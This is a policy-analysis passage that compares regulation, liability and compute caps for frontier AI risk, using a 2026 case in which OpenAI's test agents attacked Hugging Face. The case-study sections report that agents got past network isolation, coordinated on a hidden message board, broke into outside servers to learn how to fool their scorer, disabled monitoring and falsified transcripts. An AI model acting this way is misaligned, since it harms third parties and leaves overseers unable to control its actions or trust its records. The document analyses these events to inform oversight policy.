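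The experts they interviewed warned that a policy's effect depends on funding and enforcement over many years, and one wanted an enforcement criterion for every goal. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives funding and enforcement more weight. It grades the policies of seven countries and the European Union on 25 criteria in five categories. Evaluators must cite the provision behind each score and record the date the assessment closed. The framework also separates how detailed a commitment is from whether the law makes it binding, so a detailed voluntary code isn't mistaken for an enforceable duty.

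Some of the framework's criteria would expose real gaps. One is whether an auditor's adverse finding leads to a remedy, which the Great American AI Act draft left unclear. Other choices could mislead a careless reader. The framework normally excludes laws below the national level, so the American score would leave out the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The five categories also count equally by default, so a country with weak safety rules could still get a respectable average. Prabhakar and colleagues report each category separately to make this visible.

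Neither rubric measures outcomes, and both papers acknowledge this. Prabhakar and colleagues' "Effectiveness and Feasibility" category covers only whether a policy is ready to be carried out. A careful score could help an analyst estimate coverage and compliance for the audit bill, but it would add almost nothing to the estimate of how far compliance reduces the risk, where the low and high figures differed by a factor of 40. Prabhakar and colleagues say that other evaluators still need to test the rubric and that later work must compare its scores with evidence about implementation. The European Commission's first enforcement decisions under the AI Act could provide some of that evidence.

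## Comparing regulation, liability and compute controls on the same risk

A legislator who wants to stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers could make developers monitor their tests, make them pay for the damage, or limit the computing power they use. Each of these would do some good, but Congress passes few AI bills, so the legislator has to compare them. Two results from economics help with the choice, although they were developed with accidents and pollution in mind.

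### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether a company that causes harm might never face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

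Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But they don't watch their systems closely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside these companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Companies publish such figures voluntarily, each in its own way. A regulator that collected them from every developer might notice a pattern that no single company could see.

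A leading developer could easily pay for the damage from a break-in but, as the judgment-proof calculation showed, not for a trillion-dollar disaster. The victim of a break-in may not sue, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Hugging Face has since joined a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI may therefore pay Hugging Face nothing, even though it has the money and Hugging Face knows who attacked it.

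Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, where a regulator would have perhaps a dozen companies to inspect.

Developers' knowledge favours liability, but the risk of bankruptcy and the shortage of lawsuits favour regulation, more strongly as the possible harm grows. In an earlier version of the paper, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should generally face direct constraints.

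Governments can also combine regulation and liability. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) found that either can be better than the other, but that using both is generally better than using either alone. Suppose a regulator can't tell which of two developers runs dangerous tests. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm it prevents | Damages it saves the company if half of all victims sue |
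|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated test machines, at either developer** | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Live monitoring, where tests are dangerous** | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| **Live monitoring, where tests are harmless** | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Under liability alone, neither developer isolates its machines, because that would cost $4 million and save only $3 million in damages. The riskier developer buys monitoring for its dangerous tests, for a net social gain of $40 million. If the regulator required both precautions of both developers, the gain would be $34 million, because the safer developer would waste money on monitoring. The best result, $44 million, comes from requiring only isolation and letting the threat of damages lead the riskier developer to monitor its tests, so the rule can require less than it would have to without liability.

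### Caps and charges

A government that wants to limit an activity can set a quantity, such as a cap on training compute, or a price, such as a charge on every operation. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two for officials who have to choose before they know what compliance will cost. The expected advantage of the price is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)

- **Δ** is the expected gain, in dollars, from using a price instead of a quantity. If it is negative, the quantity is better.
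- **σ²** is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of risk reduction. It measures how badly officials may misjudge that cost.
- **B″** is the slope of the marginal benefit. It is normally negative, because each further unit of risk reduction prevents less harm than the one before.
- **C″** is the slope of the marginal cost. It is normally positive, because companies take the cheap precautions first.

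A fixed quantity makes companies provide the same amount of safety whatever it costs, whereas a price lets them provide less when safety turns out to be expensive. If the marginal cost is θ higher than officials expected, companies facing a price provide θ ÷ C″ fewer units, which saves money but gives the public less protection than officials planned. The formula compares the average saving with the average loss.

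Suppose the marginal cost rises by $2 million with each unit (C″ = 2), and officials typically misjudge it by $4 million (σ² = 16). If the marginal benefit falls by $1 million per unit (B″ = −1), then Δ = 16 × 1 ÷ 8 = 2, so a charge is better by $2 million. If the marginal benefit falls by $6 million per unit (B″ = −6), then Δ = 16 × (−4) ÷ 8 = −8, so a cap is better by $8 million.

A cap is better when harm rises steeply. If a slightly more capable model could do vastly more damage, a charge is too dangerous because it lets companies decide how far to go based on their costs. A charge suits harms that grow steadily with use, such as small frauds by AI agents.

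Liability is only loosely a price in this sense, because Weitzman's price is the same for every unit, whereas damages rise with the harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have good reason to stay off the steep part of the curve. Liability fails there because the company can't pay or nobody sues, the reasons Shavell gives.

The analogy with AI is weak in other ways. Officials can measure a pollutant in tonnes, but AI risk has no unit, so they would have to cap or tax training compute instead. The danger from a given amount of compute changes every year as algorithms improve. The formula also assumes that officials choose the best available cap. For AI, they would need to know roughly where harm begins to rise steeply, because a cap above that point would allow the disaster and one far below it would prohibit harmless models.

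Weitzman's simple formula treats surprises about costs as unrelated to surprises about benefits. With AI they probably go together, because an unexpectedly capable model is both more expensive to hold back and more dangerous to release. A charge would lead companies to do less about safety when it was most valuable. This strengthens the case for a cap, if officials can find a suitable quantity to cap.

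### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test case because both OpenAI, the company responsible, and outsiders have investigated it. OpenAI's account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

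OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In most tests, the agents were cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got round both restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
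| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| **5–8 July** | Security staff deal with an outage that the agents caused, and testing resumes |
| **11–13 July** | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| **19 July** | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to an investigation, and the company begins stopping the tests |
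| **20–21 July** | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible, tells Hugging Face and discloses it publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the 27 June alert. It also reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

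Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

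The outside investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and didn't check the claims in the company's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents.

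### What could have prevented or stopped the attack

A duty to monitor internal tests has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

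An alert also has to lead to action, and in June it did not. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A law that required both live monitoring and a pause might well have prevented the attack. SB 53, the only state frontier law in force at the time, required neither.

Other kinds of regulation would have done less. A licence for releasing models would not have applied, because an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations asked for more testing of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. That would cover such models, but the July attack happened during a test, so requiring more tests without secure places to run them could lead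 to more break-ins. A yearly audit would probably have missed the model, because OpenAI began training it only in May or June.

OpenAI already faced the threat of damages before July, because Hugging Face could have sued for negligence. But a court was likely to award much less than OpenAI stood to lose in other ways from an escape. After the attack, the company delayed its Astra model, paused some of its training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had run the tests despite having so much to lose, which suggests that its managers underestimated the danger rather than knowingly accepted it. Larger damages might have made them examine the danger more carefully, but a specific duty to monitor would have been a more direct remedy.

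Compute controls would have changed very little. Export controls don't apply to tests that an American company runs in the United States. A cap on training compute low enough to prevent the experimental model would probably also have prohibited GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that OpenAI sells. Limiting the compute each test could use for reasoning might have helped, because OpenAI found that agents which used far more reasoning than its products allow drove most of the activity. But that limit would also have made the tests a worse measure of what the models could do.

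OpenAI did not stop the attack sooner because nobody there knew about it. Two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced their kill switch bill on 23 July, but OpenAI could already stop its own tests and did so once it understood what was happening. The government would have needed the same information to order a stop. A faster exchange of evidence after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July might have stopped the agents up to three days earlier, before they took control of part of OpenAI's own systems. Requiring OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access it saw in late May would have helped more, because officials would have had about six weeks' warning.

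### Reporting duties and California's lawsuit

OpenAI may not have had to report even the finished attack. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the attack met all of these conditions.

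The later evidence somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which a court might not count as one of the developer's controls. It is also debatable whether a break-in that injured nobody shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. This narrowing may have made it lawful for OpenAI to say nothing to the state.

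California has instead turned to older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes:

- **Civil Code section 3494** lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which in California is roughly something that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that testing such models without adequate safeguards endangers anyone with a computer on the internet.
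- **Business and Professions Code section 17200**, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it ran its tests.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A Lawfare commentary noted that OpenAI's disclosure had described neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment, so the court may have to decide between two very different accounts. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

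According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. The fine would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance. Profits may be hard to calculate because the experimental model was never on sale.

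The court order could matter most, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests and stop them when something goes wrong. That requirement is close to the duty that might have prevented the attack. California would then have used liability law to obtain a regulation that applied only to OpenAI. The order would not bind Anthropic or Meta, which have also reported break-ins by their models during testing.

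### Stolen weights and developers abroad

Regulation looks best for the Hugging Face attack, with liability second and compute controls last. The order changes for other risks.

| Risk | Regulation | Liability | Compute controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents escape from a domestic developer's tests** | First: officials can require monitoring and a pause | Second: the developer can pay, but victims may not sue | Third: the model may be no larger than ordinary products |
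| **A thief copies a model's weights** | First: inspectors can check security in advance | Third: victims may never trace the harm to the theft | Second: the thief needs chips to use the model widely |
| **A foreign developer builds a dangerous model** | Second: officials can restrict its sales in their own market | Third: the developer may own nothing that a court can seize | First: the developer may depend on imported chips |

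A developer already has a strong reason to protect its weights, because a rival could use them. But it has less to lose from a theft than the public does if the thief is planning a cyberattack. Liability does little to make the developer account for the public's losses, because victims would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and that better security would have prevented the theft. Regulation can set a security standard before any theft happens, and engineers know much more about testing a computer network than about testing a model's intentions. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report stolen weights even when no harm has followed yet.

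Chip controls offer limited protection once a model has been stolen. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Almost any government could obtain that many. It would need far more to run thousands of copies or to train the model further, and chip controls could slow that down.

Domestic law affects a foreign developer mainly if the developer wants to sell in that market. The European Union can fine a foreign company or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but a developer that gives its weights away and has no European business has little reason to obey. Compute controls therefore rank first for developers abroad, almost by default. Evidence on export controls suggests that they delay Chinese developers by months, but it doesn't show that the delay prevents a disaster.

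### How the instruments affect one another

A government that combines instruments has to consider how each affects the others. In American negligence cases, obeying a safety regulation is usually evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof, because the regulation may set only a minimum. Some companies would like compliance to be a complete defence. In the example with two developers, that would remove the riskier one's reason to buy monitoring. The gain from using both instruments would fall from $44 million to $4 million, much less than the gain from liability alone. A complete defence makes sense only if the regulation already requires nearly everything worth doing.

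A breach of a company's own policy can also help a plaintiff. Bonta is using OpenAI's public assurances and internal policies against it. Other developers' lawyers may respond by advising their clients to keep their policies but make vaguer promises, which SB 53 allows.

Audits and disclosures supply evidence for lawsuits in the same way. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. They recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it. They also recommend letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

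American air safety law has another solution. Lawyers in damages cases can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the cause of a crash as evidence, though they can use facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI incidents would let investigators write frankly without protecting a careless developer from liability. It would not solve the problem entirely, because the most damaging facts would still reach the court.

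Strict rules can also push dangerous work to places where they don't apply. Suppose testing at home creates 100 units of risk, a new rule cuts the risk of each test by 30 percent, and tests that move abroad become 50 percent riskier than they were. If a share d of the tests moves, the total risk is

70 × (1 − d) + 150 × d = 70 + 80d

If no tests move abroad, the rule cuts the risk from 100 to 70. If a fifth of them move, it cuts the risk only to 86, and if more than 37.5 percent move, it makes the world less safe. Moving the tests wouldn't protect people at home either, since agents can attack an American website from a data centre anywhere.

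Nobody has measured how much frontier AI work would move abroad in response to a safety rule. Chips and staff are expensive to relocate, which should limit movement in the short term. Chip controls can also block moves to some countries, which is a reason to use them alongside domestic regulation, even if they would do little alone.

Developers can also move work to outside firms in the same country. Meta blamed one of its break-ins on Irregular, an outside firm that was testing its model and had mistakenly given the model internet access. If a monitoring duty covered only tests that developers ran themselves, they could avoid it by hiring contractors. The duty should cover all testing of a developer's model, including tests run by other firms.

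### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI disaster that an average of their estimates may be meaningless. An analyst can instead describe several plausible futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. One method uses regret, which is the difference between a policy's cost in a given future and the cost of the best policy for that future. The table shows invented costs in billions of dollars, including harm, compliance and delay.

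| Option | Frequent small break-ins | Disaster at a domestic developer | Disaster from a foreign developer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | 4 | 90 | 62 | 60 |
| **Duty to monitor tests and stop them** | 5 | 50 | 61 | 20 |
| **Licence for every advanced model** | 20 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| **Compute cap with chip controls** | 40 | 35 | 45 | 36 |

The monitoring duty isn't the best option in any of the three futures, but it is never more than $20 billion worse than the best. Someone who can't say which future is likely has good reason to choose it. But the result depends on the estimates. If the monitoring duty left a cost of $65 billion in a domestic disaster instead of $50 billion, it could be as much as $35 billion worse than the best option, and the licence would be the safer choice.

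Regret also leaves out what people know about probabilities. If small break-ins and a domestic disaster were the only possibilities, strict liability would have a lower expected cost than the monitoring duty as long as the chance of disaster was below 2.4 percent. An advocate can also change which policy ranks first by adding an extreme future to the table, so it helps to ask who chose the futures and whether removing one changes the result. Break-even analysis can then show how likely the remaining disaster would have to be to justify the extra cost.

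The comparison should include when each instrument starts to work. If the yearly risk is constant, a rule that removes 40 percent of it but takes two years to begin prevents as much harm over four years as one that removes 20 percent from the start. If the risk is greatest in the first two years, the weaker rule prevents more. New federal regulation could take 18 months or more to begin. Negligence law already exists, but its corrections can come very late. Ten Californian cities and counties pursued a public nuisance case against lead paint makers that began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. If California's case against OpenAI took a tenth as long, the company would probably have replaced the models in question several times before the case ended.

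Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A legislature can repeal a monitoring duty, and a judge can amend an order. The effects of chip controls are harder to reverse, because a country that has built its own chip industry in response won't close it when the controls end. OpenAI's pause after the July attack was costly, but the company was resuming some of the work by late August. A developer that releases a dangerous model's weights, however, can't take them back.
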